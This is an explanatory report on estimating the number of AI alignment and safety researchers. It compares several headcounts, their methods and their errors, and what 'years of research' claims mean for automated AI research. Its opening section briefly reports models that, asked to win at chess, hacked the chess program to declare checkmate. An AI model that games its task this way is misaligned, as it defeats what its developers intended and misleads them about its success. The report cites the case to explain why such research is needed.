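# How many people work on AI alignment, and what "decades of alignment research in months" means against that number

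## Who counts as an alignment researcher, and in what units

AI alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and on checking that they do. Developers train a language model on enormous amounts of text, then reward some of its outputs and penalise others, instead of writing its behaviour line by line, so the model can behave in ways they didn't intend. *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, an overview by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a case in which researchers asked some models only to win a game of chess, and the models hacked the chess program so that it declared checkmate. Alignment researchers look for training methods that don't reward such behaviour, and for ways to catch it when a model's work is too complicated for people to check.

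Alignment is one part of technical AI safety research. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025), by a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, divides that field into branches. The alignment branch covers teaching models the right objectives, supervising models whose outputs people cannot easily judge, how strong optimisation goes wrong, and alignment among several agents. Other branches cover security against attackers, robustness when conditions change, interpretability (working out how a model computes its answers), and evaluation and monitoring. The taxonomy excludes research on policy and governance.

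Most headcounts measure technical AI safety as a whole, and some writers treat "AI safety" and "alignment" as synonyms. In *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, Stephen McAleese, who counted the field in 2022 and again in 2025, defines "AI safety", also known as alignment, as work to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or of something about as bad and as permanent. Such counts therefore overstate the number of alignment researchers in the narrow sense by however many people work on other branches of technical AI safety.

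The number of alignment researchers matters because some plans for safe AI rely on AI systems to do much of the research, and their proponents speak of many years of work in a few months. "Years of research" is ambiguous unless they state the size of the human field they are comparing against. Suppose a company's systems produce in six months what 3,000 full-time researchers would produce in a year. That is five years of work for a field of 600 people, but only one year for a field of 3,000.

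### The units

Governments count research staff using definitions in the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*. The manual defines a full-time equivalent (FTE) as the hours a person spends on research in a given period, divided by the hours people conventionally work in that period. A professor who spends two days of a five-day week on research counts as 0.4 FTE. McAleese counts the same way, so two part-timers who each work 20 hours a week count as one researcher.

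The OECD's reason for preferring this to a plain headcount applies well to AI safety, where many people split their time. Including only those whose main job is research understates the effort, and including everyone who does any research at all overstates it. The manual also advises statisticians to check whether anyone below 0.1 FTE, about 20 working days a year, contributes enough to include. And it caps every person at one FTE a year, however late they stay at the office. (That cap has no counterpart for software that runs all night, so comparisons between AI labour and human labour have to go by output instead of hours.)

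A researcher-year is the work that one full-time human researcher does in a year. Six people who each spend two months on a project do one researcher-year of work. A field-year is the work that the whole field, at its current size, does in a year. A September 2025 count found about 600 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety, so a field-year at that date is about 600 researcher-years. A project that employs twelve people for a year uses 2% of that, or about one week of the whole field's work. If the field doubled, a field-year would be about 1,200 researcher-years.

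None of these units measures how good the work is. A newcomer and the most productive person in the field each count as one FTE, though output is very uneven. McAleese fitted a standard curve to six months of posts on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers publish alignment work. With about 80 people writing one post each, the curve implies that about 16 wrote two and six wrote three. Posts are also a poor measure of progress, but they give some idea of how much output varies, which an FTE count doesn't show.

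People who count AI safety researchers have also mostly had to decide for themselves who qualifies as a researcher, and their definitions differ. The OECD defines researchers as professionals who conceive or create new knowledge. It classifies people by the tasks they perform, regardless of job title or degree, and counts technicians and support staff separately. UNESCO's *Goal 9*, a guide to one of the United Nations' development indicators, applies the OECD definitions to more than 120 countries, using data from national surveys. McAleese uses "researcher" for anyone who works on AI safety, including engineers and analysts, and drew his data from staff web pages, LinkedIn and people at the organisations.

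### Three rules for inclusion

Benjamin Hilton's January 2023 article, *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working on reducing AI risk*, uses a narrow definition. It counts researchers, engineers and other staff who seem to work directly on reducing the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI. It excludes people still building skills for a future safety job, and machine learning engineers whose systems might serve safety research but have another main purpose. It also excludes indirect work, even where it might help, including much of AI ethics and much safety work on lesser harms.

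In an earlier forum discussion, Hilton called his definitions "quite strict" and said he would not count even the time he had spent writing the 80,000 Hours article on AI risk. He defended the focus on existential risk because he thought a lot of work on lesser AI harms does not also help reduce that risk, whereas much policy work on ordinary pandemics also helps against the very worst ones. He granted that people outside his count do plenty of relevant work.

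Whether someone counts under this direct-work rule depends on what their work is for, which an outsider has to judge. Hilton judged it by whether a research agenda seemed to be about AI safety in particular. He said his uncertainty covered the choice of definition as well as the data.

McAleese starts from nearly the same definition, but because web pages show people's employers more clearly than their purposes, he lists the organisations that work on AI safety and estimates how many full-time researchers each one has. This method mostly counts staff at organisations that describe themselves as working on AI safety. 80,000 Hours makes that criticism of a 2025 total of 1,100 people, technical and non-technical together, and guesses that "a few thousand" people now work on major AI risks. 80,000 Hours also published Hilton's much lower guess, in a 2022 article that the newer overview replaced,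 as Qureshi (2025) explains in *New 80,000 Hours problem profile on the risks of power-seeking AI*. The difference between the two guesses comes partly from growth and partly from a looser counting rule, but nothing published cleanly separates the two effects.

Scholars also use the organisation rule. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a comparison of research communities, expanded an existing collection of AI safety papers by going through 35 labs and a set of named individuals. The labs range from Redwood Research, a small safety organisation, to Google Research and Meta. An author's employment at Meta gives almost no indication of whether a given paper concerns safety, so the researchers still had to pick out the relevant papers.

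Gavin Leech took a far wider view in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*. For Leech, AI safety is anything that helps to solve the problem of controlling artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as people across most mental work. Who does the work, and why, is beside the point. To estimate how much of this "de facto" safety work universities do, he divides academic AI research into a share C that goes to capabilities (making systems do more) and a share S that goes to the safety of current systems. A fraction CS of the capabilities work also improves the safety of current systems, and a fraction SL of work on current safety carries over to AGI. The relevant share of academic AI is then

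SR = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

An example with invented inputs shows how the formula works. If 900 of 1,000 academics work on capabilities, 50 work on the safety of current systems, and 5% of the capabilities work doubles as safety work, the total is equivalent to 95 people working on safety. If a fifth of that work carries over to AGI, 19 of them count; if half does, 47 or 48 do. Leech then treats adjacent academic work as 80% less effective than explicit work on AGI, which reduces the 19 to fewer than four. Leech estimates that 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists work on AI, so on these invented inputs they would add the equivalent of 320 to 390 dedicated researchers, more than half of the September 2025 count.

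A broader definition of the field can still depend on researchers' aims. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that a research project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm, large or small, from AI systems. This includes research on bias, privacy and misinformation as well as extinction. Someone who makes image classifiers more robust for purely commercial reasons falls outside this definition but inside Leech's. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of peer-reviewed research, also argues for a more inclusive picture of the field, but concedes that its restriction to peer-reviewed work leaves out a significant part of it.

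### Five people, three rules

The disagreement is easier to see in particular people.

| | Direct work on existential risk | Staff of AI safety organisations | Any work that improves safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctoral student working on robustness | Only if the thesis concerns catastrophic failures | Only if the student's research group is on the list | Yes, at a discount |
| Engineer who trains models from human feedback | Usually no | Only if the engineer's team is on the list | Yes |
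| Fellow still in training | No | Yes, if the counter lists the programme | Yes, for research done |
| Content-safety employee | No | Depends on how the counter divides up the company | In part |
| Academic wholly on safety who never uses the term | Yes, if the counter finds them | No | Yes |

A thesis on preventing a system from failing when someone adds noise to its input is close to Leech's example of a blurred line, because a system that noise can reliably break is both unsafe and not very useful. Hilton's guidelines count only time spent on work that seems related to existential risk, so they exclude most such theses but might include one on keeping a model's safeguards intact under attack. Under the organisation rule, the topic hardly matters. McAleese's 2022 list includes the Algorithmic Alignment Group at MIT, so a student there counts, but an MIT student with the same topic and a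 supervisor outside the group may not. In official statistics, the OECD treats doctoral students who do research as researchers.

The totals depend most on whether they include engineers who work on reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this technique, people judge a model's outputs and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. The CHAI taxonomy classifies it as alignment, and 80,000 Hours lists it among the ways to give AI systems safe goals, while noting that developers use it on most of their leading models. It is therefore both a safety technique and an ordinary step in making a product. Hilton excludes engineers whose systems have some other main purpose, which would remove most of the people who do this work.

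Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), a yearly survey of research agendas, calls this kind of work "iterative alignment". It estimates that more than 500 FTEs "in some sense" do it, mostly in the teams that refine models after their initial training. If the count of 600 includes few of these people, adding them would nearly double it. The review's companion page, *Methodology*, describes the agenda as enormous, leaderless and "unselfconscious", which seems fair, since people may do alignment work all day without thinking of it as a field.

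Hilton and McAleese disagree about whether to count fellows. Hilton excludes people who are skilling up. McAleese's revised 2022 estimate includes participants in programmes such as SERI MATS, which pairs newcomers with established researchers, in its category for people outside the listed organisations. One of his readers recalled about 31 fellows in that programme's summer 2022 round. If 31 people work full-time for three months, they make up fewer than eight FTEs over a year, so counting them as 31 overstates their work fourfold.

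Content-safety staff work on problems such as hate speech, banned accounts and attempts to get round a model's refusals. Arb Research's list of safety teams at Anthropic includes Trust and Safety, and its list for Google DeepMind includes a group that bans accounts and trains models to refuse. The same review excludes misuse from its scope, so a count based on its team lists would be larger than one based on its scope statement. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would clearly include research on toxic outputs. Under the OECD's test, someone who develops a new way to detect abuse counts as a researcher because they create knowledge, but someone who reviews flagged conversations does not, whatever their department is called.

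The remaining case is an academic who works wholly on safety but never says so. Hilton's definition includes this person because it goes by the purpose of the work, but Hilton relied partly on a database of known organisations and could easily have missed someone who appears in none of them. The organisation rule necessarily misses them. Literature searches can also miss them. Arb Research collected preprints with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" (a term included because some academics prefer it) in the title or abstract, and added all papers by about 120 known safety researchers. Someone who writes about "reliable reward inference" and is not among the 120 could still be missed, and the *Methodology* page warns that a researcher's omission is not strong evidence that their work is irrelevant.

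### Whether the aim of the work should matter

A reader of Hilton's 2023 estimate objected that a strict rule discounts the many researchers whose work is technically indistinguishable from that of people "directly working on x-risks" (existential risks). The objection has some force, since a paper on adversarial attacks is equally useful whether the person who wrote it worries about extinction or wants a career in computer vision. The reader added that people who aim to reduce existential risk agree little on which work does so, which makes their aim weak evidence that their work is useful.

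The usual reply is that the two people mostly write different papers. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, answered Leech that alignment probably needs "really focused attention", and that research by people with other aims will probably not help much with the core problems. He gave Leech perhaps a 30% chance of being roughly right about the relative contributions. His own guess was that the dedicated safety community does about 70% of the work, weighted by value, which would require a much steeper discount than 80%. Another commenter pointed out that animal welfare is a neglected cause despite the huge academic literature on animals.

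In some fields, though, indirect work has contributed more than direct work. According to an 80,000 Hours passage raised in the same discussion, most progress against ageing probably comes from general biomedical research, very little of which targets ageing. Whether alignment is more like ageing or animal welfare is an empirical question about how far results carry over, and nobody in the discussion had data. One participant thought that not knowing about the larger problem might cut the usefulness of someone's work by 10%, but would not have been surprised by 98%. At those rates, 1,000 adjacent researchers would be equivalent to 900 or 20 dedicated ones. Leech wrote afterwards that his model could be extremely useful if anyone could replace the headcount with "any proxy at all" for productivity on the real problem.

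A strict count is probably the better measure of how many people are trying to solve alignment, but a poor measure of how much work bears on it. For claims about automated research, the right count depends on what the AI systems will do. If the promise is progress on problems such as supervising systems more capable than any human, the baseline should be the people who work on those problems, and the strict count is closer. If the promised work includes routine training from human feedback, the baseline should also include the engineers who do that today.

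Counting automated work by a loose rule and human researchers by a strict one inflates the result. Suppose automated researchers produce 1,200 researcher-years of work in a year, half of it aimed at existential risk and half of it routine feedback training. Dividing the full 1,200 by a strict count of 600 people gives two field-years. Applying the strict rule to both gives one field-year, and applying the loose rule to both, which adds 500 engineers to the human field, gives about 1.1.

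## Counting organisation by organisation

The baseline of 600 comes from McAleese, a software engineer who estimated that there were about 300 technical FTEs in September 2022 and about 600 in September 2025. He changed his list of organisations, the categories and the estimating procedure between the two counts, so they are not directly comparable.

### The 2022 count

Before the first count, most published figures were rough guesses. In *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, McAleese collected several: about 50 people working full-time on technical AI safety in 2020, fewer than 100 in 2021, and between 100 and 200 in 2022.

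He then made his own table of 21 organisations. He trusted web pages listing an organisation's researchers most, followed by answers from people who work there, author names on its publications, and LinkedIn's employee figures. For each organisation he recorded a best estimate, a 95% confidence interval, and his overall confidence. He estimated 12 people at Redwood Research (10 to 20, high confidence) and 15 at Anthropic (5 to 40, low confidence).

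The best estimates add up to 277, which he rounded to 300. The lower bounds add up to 99 and the upper bounds to 558, and he gave those sums as the range for the whole field. Adding the bounds makes sense only if all the estimates are off in the same direction. If the errors were independent, many would cancel, and the range would be very roughly 190 to 360. The wide range is probably safer, because one person made all the estimates by much the same method, and a habit such as overlooking part-time staff would lower every row.

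The largest row is "Other", with 80 people, or 29% of the 2022 total. It covers independent researchers, students and people in training programmes. An earlier version of the table had a row for Alignment Forum authors, but a reader objected that several of the most prominent ones were already counted under their employers. McAleese then went through everyone who had posted on the forum in the previous six months and put those who worked at none of the listed organisations in the new row.

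In response to other corrections from readers, McAleese cut the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) from 30 to 25 and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) from 15 to 10. In his separate table of governance and policy staff, he removed two organisations that seemed to have no full-time researchers and raised OpenAI and DeepMind from 5 to 10 each. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, who had earlier guessed 100, commented that he had also arrived at 300 and thought it more likely to be too high than too low.

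### The 2025 count, step by step

For the second count, in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, McAleese (2025) first looked for organisations using Google Search and Gemini Deep Research, a Google tool that searches the web and reports what it finds. Ryan Kidd of MATS, the training programme formerly called SERI MATS, also gave him data on organisations.

McAleese then looked at each organisation's team page, LinkedIn, and its publications and who had worked on them. From these he settled on a number of FTEs, which he described as "an intuitive guess". Finally, he added up the numbers and subtracted the groups that had closed.

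McAleese explained most of this only when readers asked. One wanted to know whether Gemini had supplied the staff numbers as well as the names, which would have been a serious weakness because language models can make up plausible headcounts. He answered that he had used Gemini to find organisations, then visited their websites himself to estimate their staff numbers.

Most employees at large AI companies don't work on safety, so a general staff list is little help. For these companies, McAleese explained in the comments, he instead looked at research agendas and publications and estimated how many people worked on them. He included teams that work full-time on technical safety or interpretability, such as Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team. This rule leaves out an engineer who spends one day a week on safety, although that engineer should count as 0.2 FTE.

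The 2025 table has no bounds or confidence ratings, so readers can't tell which figures are less certain. In the 2022 table, they could see that the Anthropic figure was much less certain than the Redwood one.

As first published, McAleese's count listed 70 organisations with 645 FTEs, of which 68 organisations with 620 FTEs were still active. The versions now on the discussion site LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum give 629 FTEs listed and 604 active. The drop of 16 comes from a correction to the figure for one organisation, Apart Research. In both the original and corrected counts, the 25 FTEs listed but no longer active were the staff of three groups that closed in 2024: MIRI's technical research team, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and an alignment group at New York University.

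The rows of the first table add up to 649, four more than the stated total, and the corrected table has 69 rows, not the 70 still given in the text. These small errors don't affect the estimate of "about 600", but they are a reason not to quote 604 or 620 as exact.

### What the 600 consists of

Ten organisations account for 287 of the 604 active FTEs, or nearly half. In the table below, OpenAI is added for comparison.

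| Organisation | What it is | FTEs in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Government body that tests advanced AI | 50 |
| Anthropic | AI company | 40 |
| METR | Non-profit that measures what AI systems can do | 31 |
| Google DeepMind | AI company | 30 |
| Apart Research | Organiser of research hackathons and projects | 30 |
| Goodfire | Interpretability company | 29 |
| MATS | Training programme | 20 |
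| Stanford Center for AI Safety | University centre | 20 |
| Apollo Research | Organisation that tests models for deception | 19 |
| Constellation | Hub for safety researchers | 18 |
| OpenAI | AI company | 15 |

Of the 66 active rows, 38 have five FTEs or fewer, and together they account for only 128 FTEs. A mistake about a typical small group would therefore barely change the total, while a mistake about the UK institute or Anthropic could change it by several per cent.

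The larger entries are also mostly round numbers. Of the 25 rows with ten or more FTEs, 20 are multiples of five. METR's 31, Goodfire's 29 and Apollo's 19 look as if someone counted names on a page. Precision would help most for the UK institute and the three big companies, but their figures of 50, 40, 30 and 15 look like guesses.

One reader was surprised that the table listed so few safety researchers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Those two companies and OpenAI together account for 85 FTEs, 14% of the total. If McAleese had missed half of their safety staff, the true total would be 689. For these three companies alone to raise the total to 1,200, they would need to employ about 680 safety researchers, eight times as many as he counted.

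It is harder to say how many of the 600 do alignment research in the narrow sense, because McAleese gives each organisation a single category. All 40 people at Anthropic count as interpretability researchers, and all 15 at OpenAI as working on the safety of language models. A rough count that leaves out three evaluation organisations (100 FTEs), five AI security groups (21) and a forecasting group (5) gives 478. Leaving out the interpretability groups too gives 356. Both figures are probably too low, since some evaluation work checks whether models pursue what their developers intend.

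### Where the second 300 came from

Enough rows appear in both tables to show which ones account for the doubling. In the comparison below, the 2022 figures are McAleese's best estimates, and the 2025 figures exclude groups that had closed.

| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations named in the 2022 table | 197 | 223 |
| "Other": independents, students, trainees | 80 | no such row |
| Groups that existed by 2022 but were not in that table | – | 143 |
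| Groups that started after 2022 | – | 238 |
| Total | 277 | 604 |

The organisations that McAleese already knew about in 2022 barely grew in total, from 197 to 223 FTEs. Anthropic rose from 15 to 40 and Apart Research from 4 to 30, but OpenAI fell from 20 to 15, the Center for AI Safety fell from 10 to 5, and three groups closed. Most of the overall increase came from organisations new to the table, many of which already existed in 2022. For example, the Stanford centre, which McAleese dates to 2018, adds 20 FTEs to the 2025 count and none to the 2022 count.

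Some of the 143 FTEs at older groups were probably in the 2022 total under "Other", which included people in MATS and doctoral students. The rest were added by a better search. The better search accounts for about 63 FTEs if all 80 people in "Other" belonged to groups that later got their own rows, and for all 143 if none did. The field grew a lot, but more slowly than the count.

The missing "Other" row has the opposite effect. The 2025 count gives only two people their own rows, Steven Byrnes and Roman Yampolskiy, and no longer counts other independent researchers unless a listed group includes them. McAleese said in reply to a comment that he might add such a category. If it still had 80 people, none of them also counted in the listed programmes, the 2025 total would be 684.

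### Errors that readers found

The clearest mistake was that Apart Research appeared twice, once with 10 FTEs and once with 40. A reader asked whether one row stood for the core team and the other for volunteers at its hackathons. McAleese replied that it was just a mistake and that he would remove the duplicate. The corrected table has a single row with 30, which matches neither original number. This lowered Apart's total from 50 to 30 and the sum of all rows by about 3%. The revised figure may well be better, but such a large change in one edit suggests how rough the estimates for individual organisations are.

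McAleese's count for CHAI errs in the other direction. He put it at 10, but a member of the centre, commenting on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, called this a major undercount and estimated 18 technical FTEs. The member also warned that the centre's website isn't a perfect guide, because some of the people on it don't work on AI safety. A commenter had made the same point about the website in the 2022 discussion. McAleese's figure for the group has gone from 30 to 25 to 10, though apparently anyone who worked there could have given him a better one. He had asked insiders in 2022, but he doesn't mention doing so in his description of the 2025 method.

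Another reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team had "40+ people", while the table lists 30. Outsiders suggested their own numbers for two technical entries, which raise the combined count for those entries from 40 to at least 58, an increase of at least 45%. Two entries are a tiny sample, and people are perhaps more likely to report missing colleagues than an overcount.

They sometimes report overcounts, too. A researcher at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge pointed out that its 25 FTEs in the non-technical table covered a broad range of work in ethics and the humanities, and that maybe a quarter of this work concerned the governance of transformative AI. McAleese replied that he had guessed what fraction of each non-technical organisation worked on safety, might have guessed too high in some cases, and could lower this one. The correction would not affect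 the 600, which covers only technical work, but it shows how the method can overcount when an organisation does several things.

The technical table also includes people who would not count as researchers under a strict definition. In his November 2025 essay *AI safety undervalues founders*, Ryan Kidd names MATS, Constellation, the London Initiative for Safe AI, PIBBSS and Apart Research among the organisations that do "field-building", which means they recruit, train or house researchers. The table lists 83 FTEs at these five organisations. Some of them do research, including the fellows if McAleese counted them, but others run programmes and offices. The table may also count someone twice, once at a shared workspace and once at the organisation that pays them.

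The search also missed some organisations. The CHAI member said the most obvious gap was Chinese groups, such as one in Beijing that openly describes its work as AI safety and "superalignment" (the alignment of systems much more capable than people). The technical table has one Chinese entry, Yaodong Yang's group at Peking University, with 10 FTEs. A search in English through Google's tools would favour groups with English websites. The CHAI member also suggested looking at American "Responsible AI" initiatives, such as one at Carnegie Mellon University, though whether these belong in the count depends on the definition of safety, which the post did not specify.

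Another reader thought McAleese had left out dozens of organisations that do at least some safety work. McAleese replied that he had never come across the ones the reader named and would work on including them. Kidd's essay mentions roughly 150 organisations that promote AI safety. The two corrected tables have 114 rows, and six organisations appear in both. That leaves about 40 unaccounted for, although Kidd's figure probably includes groups that do no research. If 20 of the 40 did technical work and had five people each, about the typical size in the table, they would add 100 FTEs.

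The biggest gap is probably people who work on safety outside safety organisations. The CHAI member argued that the post had measured "the number of people working at AI safety organizations", which significantly underestimates the number who work on AI safety. The member knew this firsthand about universities and expected it to be true elsewhere. The member acknowledged that some employees of safety organisations do other work, but thought the undercount should outweigh that.

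McAleese agreed completely and said that he was using the staff of safety organisations as a proxy for the whole field. As an example of someone he would miss, he gave a researcher who works on language models in general and splits their time between ordinary benchmarks and new alignment methods. The CHAI member added that some researchers work almost entirely on safety but don't call it that. A corrected count would add a fraction of an FTE for each researcher of the first kind and a whole one for each of the second. Nobody in the discussion estimated how many there are of either kind.

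Some of these errors can be roughly estimated. Correcting CHAI and Google DeepMind adds about 18 FTEs, and restoring the "Other" row adds as many as 80. Removing the field-building organisations entirely subtracts 83. These adjustments nearly cancel, leaving a total of about 620. The remaining errors are missing organisations and uncounted researchers outside safety organisations, and correcting either would raise the total.

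### Whether the count is 50 to 100% too low

One reader of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* tried to estimate the undercount from how much McAleese's figures for past years had risen between his two counts. His 2022 series showed fewer than 50 technical researchers for 2016, and his 2025 series showed more than 100.

The reader proposed that each time McAleese counts, he finds people he had missed before who had been doing safety work for years. If so, the latest count must also be missing people he will find later, and the size of past revisions indicates how many. On that basis, the reader suggested that the true figure for 2025 was 50 to 100% higher than the count of 600 FTEs, or between 900 and 1,200.

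Estimating the current number from past revisions works only if the revisions come from late discoveries, and most of the revisions here don't. Epidemiologists use much the same method to estimate current cases in an outbreak, from how far earlier weeks' figures rose as late reports came in. McAleese replied that he had included more organisations, but had also changed how he estimated their past sizes. He had previously assumed that each organisation grew steadily from its founding, and he now assigns it its present size in every year.

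The second reason explains nearly all of the change for 2016. The groups that existed by then have 108 FTEs in the 2025 table, 99 of them at groups already in the 2022 series and nine at groups McAleese added later. Google DeepMind accounts for 30 FTEs in the new 2016 figure because it had 30 in 2025. Another commenter, who remembered the field in 2015, thought the revised number for that year was too high, and McAleese agreed, so the upward revision isn't evidence that the original number was too low.

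A better test is to use the 2025 search to estimate how many people the 2022 count missed. Groups that existed by 2022 but had no row in that year's table have 143 FTEs in the 2025 count. Some of the 80 people listed under "Other" in 2022 belonged to these groups, so the 2022 total of 277 was too low by somewhere between 23% and 52%. This range probably overstates the undercount, because it uses the groups' 2025 sizes and most of them were presumably smaller in 2022. If the 2025 count missed the same proportion of people, the true figure for September 2025 is between about 740 and 920.

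This test also misses anyone McAleese never found. He looked for safety organisations both times, so an academic who works on safety without using the term is missing from both tables. The reader's range of 900 to 1,200 could therefore be right, but past revisions are weak evidence for it. The case for the upper end depends on how many people do safety work in universities and in companies' ordinary product teams, and on whether they should count.

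If the baseline were 900 to 1,200 instead of 600, the same amount of automated research would equal half to two-thirds as many field-years.

One reader asked McAleese for a follow-up in 2026, but he had not posted one by the middle of that year. His only later piece on the state of the field was Arb Research's December 2025 review of research agendas, which he co-wrote. The figure of 600 therefore describes the field as of September 2025 and leaves out everyone who has joined since.

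## Counting by pooled estimates, company staff and papers

McAleese's method misses people who do safety work outside safety organisations. One way to include them is to assume that some share of academic AI research counts as safety work, as Hilton did in one of the three estimates behind the figure 80,000 Hours published in January 2023. That figure is out of date, but Hilton gave a range for every number in it, and none of the later counts has a range.

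### Hilton's three estimates

80,000 Hours wanted the number to show how neglected the problem was. Until 19 December 2022, its page gave a total of 300 people, about two-thirds of them in technical research. Hilton had spent three or four hours on that estimate, and he spent about two days on its replacement, which was 400. He said the rise came from a better estimate, not from any notable change in the field.

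He began with AI Watch, a database of organisations and their staff. For each organisation, he used the total number of people listed, the number listed in 2022 and the number who were researchers to judge how many FTEs worked directly on existential risk. He warned that his estimate could be too low if the database lacked some organisations, or too high if it counted people twice or still listed people who had left.

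For another estimate, Hilton started with the organisations in Gavin Leech's count, then added a share of academic computer science and an allowance for relevant academic work in other fields. Leech had designed his formula for a much broader definition of safety work, so Hilton changed the fractions to fit his stricter one. He also used McAleese's 2022 table, with minor changes to its categories.

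| Starting point | Technical FTEs (90% interval) | Governance and strategy FTEs (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| AI Watch database | 196 (76 to 536) | 151 (51 to 359) |
| Leech's method, adapted | 580 (125 to 1,848) | 100 (48 to 268) |
| McAleese's count, adapted | 267 (110 to 552) | 81 (36 to 193) |

Hilton thought each interval had a 90% chance of containing the true number. The AI Watch and McAleese versions give almost the same total, 347 and 348, but McAleese's has 71 more people in technical work and 70 fewer in governance. Some of that difference may come from the sources classifying the same people differently.

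Hilton combined the three figures with a geometric mean, which means multiplying them together and taking the cube root:

(196 × 580 × 267)^(1/3) ≈ 312

The ordinary average would be 348. A geometric mean gives less weight to a single very high figure. It suits quantities for which guessing half the true value is as likely as guessing double. Hilton assumed something similar when he combined the intervals, treating the distributions as roughly lognormal, which means that errors multiply rather than add.

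The same calculation for governance gives 107, which brings the total to 419. Hilton published this as "around 400", with a 90% interval of 200 to 1,000, and said that about three-quarters were technical. Quoting 400 as Hilton's number of technical researchers therefore overstates it by more than a quarter.

He also estimated the number of support staff, using the average ratio of researchers to all staff at organisations with enough data. His estimate was 770, with a very wide interval of 2 to 2,357.

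### How much the academic share matters

The estimate adapted from Leech is nearly three times the AI Watch estimate, and universities probably account for most of the difference. If the organisations on Leech's list had 230 technical staff, about midway between the other two estimates, the remaining 350 FTEs would be academic work. Leech estimates that 84,000 to 103,000 academics work in AI, so this would be equivalent to about four in every thousand of them researching safety full-time.

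That share is a judgement about how much other people's research helps with existential risk, and it can't be determined from staff lists. Doubling the share would raise the estimate from 580 to 930. Hilton's upper bound of 1,848 implies a share just under 2%, which doesn't seem absurd for a field where many people work on robustness or interpretability.

Pooling hides most of this sensitivity. Doubling the academic share raises the pooled figure only from 312 to 365, and removing academics lowers it to 229. This stability comes from averaging and isn't evidence that the figure is right. If universities do a lot of relevant work, the estimate that includes them is the best of the three, and averaging it with two that mostly leave them out makes the result less accurate.

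### Why three estimates are not three independent checks

Hilton expected his errors to roughly cancel out, as they often do in a Fermi estimate (a quick calculation from several guessed quantities), but that happens only if some guesses are too high and others too low. All three of his estimates start from lists of known safety organisations, so little-known groups are likely to be missing from all of them. He also decided what counted as direct work for each estimate, and if he was too strict, all three figures are too low.

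Given Hilton's numbers, the 90% range around 312 would be about 170 to 580, a factor of about three and a half, if the errors in the three technical estimates were independent. If the errors always moved together, it would be about 110 to 890, a factor of eight. His published interval for the whole field spans a factor of five, so he doesn't seem to have treated the estimates as fully independent, which was sensible.

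For the same reason, the closeness of Hilton's 312 to McAleese's 2022 total of 277 means little. McAleese's table is one of Hilton's three inputs. The geometric mean of the other two is 337, which is still fairly close, but those two figures differ by a factor of three.

Hilton thought more work on the estimate would not be worth the time, since a field of 300 and a field of 400 are both very small and the advice to readers would be the same. He was probably right for someone choosing a career, but precision matters much more for a claim that AI will do decades of alignment research in months. The same amount of research equals five times as many field-years if the field has 200 people as it does if the field has 1,000.

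### Staff at AI companies

McAleese's least certain figures include those for the big AI companies: 85 FTEs for Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI together.

The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026) wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. She based this on what she called a rough estimate of AI companies' staffing. She was mainly concerned that the companies' investment in safety roles looked like "a rounding error" next to the money they spend on making their systems more powerful.

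An airliner on that route carries roughly 200 to 400 passengers, so Olson's comparison is compatible with both McAleese's 85 and a number four times as large, especially if it covers more companies. It suggests hundreds of people rather than thousands, but it can't replace a count.

A company tally also depends heavily on which jobs the counter includes. Arb Research estimates that iterative alignment alone has 500 or more FTEs. Someone who counts only researchers studying whether models deceive their developers would get less than half that number.

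Companies don't publish their staffing, so another approach is to look at the research they publish. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, a post on LessWrong, gives the share of each company's research output that is about safety. It opens with a warning that this measurement is accurate but may not reflect how much of its research effort each company devotes to safety.

The comments under *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* explain why. The companies don't publish most of their work on making language models more capable, while Google DeepMind publishes a lot of science unrelated to its chatbots. The analysis also left out many safety posts, including ones on red-teaming and on an evaluation exercise that Anthropic and OpenAI ran together.

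Safety's share of a company's papers can be very different from its share of the staff. For example, a hypothetical company has 1,000 researchers, 100 of them on safety, and each writes one paper a year. If the company publishes all 100 safety papers but only 180 of the other 900, safety makes up 36% of its publications and 10% of its staff. At Google DeepMind, the published science would instead lower safety's share of publications.

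### Conference papers

Counting papers across the whole field avoids the question of who employs whom. Silva and Oduro (2026) did this in *Whose Safety?* to find out whether AI safety research deals with harm to Black communities. They first had to decide which papers were about safety. Of 2,182 safety papers, eight mention race and none names Black communities.

Silva and Oduro collected the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from the main tracks of ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Four cover machine learning, three language processing and three AI ethics. They gave a language model written definitions and had it put each paper into one of four classes: safety, ethics, reliability and explanation, or general machine learning. A keyword search would have worked badly, because "alignment" can also mean lining up two images and "bias" can be a statistical term.

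Their definition of safety covers only research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and other catastrophic risks. Interpretability research counts if it gives general insight into how models work, even if it studies toy models. Research on attacks against language models also counts, but research on making narrow image classifiers more robust does not, so a doctoral student working on that would not be counted.

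In the first stage of classification, the model kept any paper it was unsure about, which left 3,172 possible safety papers. A newer version of the model then read each of these again with a much longer prompt and rated the safety concern as a side note, a goal equal to others, or the primary goal. Silva and Oduro dropped the papers in which safety was a side note, which left 2,182.

They checked the labels by running samples through a model from another company. The two models agreed on whether to keep a paper at the screening stage for 98% of papers. They agreed on whether safety or ethics was more than a side note for 85%, but most papers pass that test, so the models would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.46.

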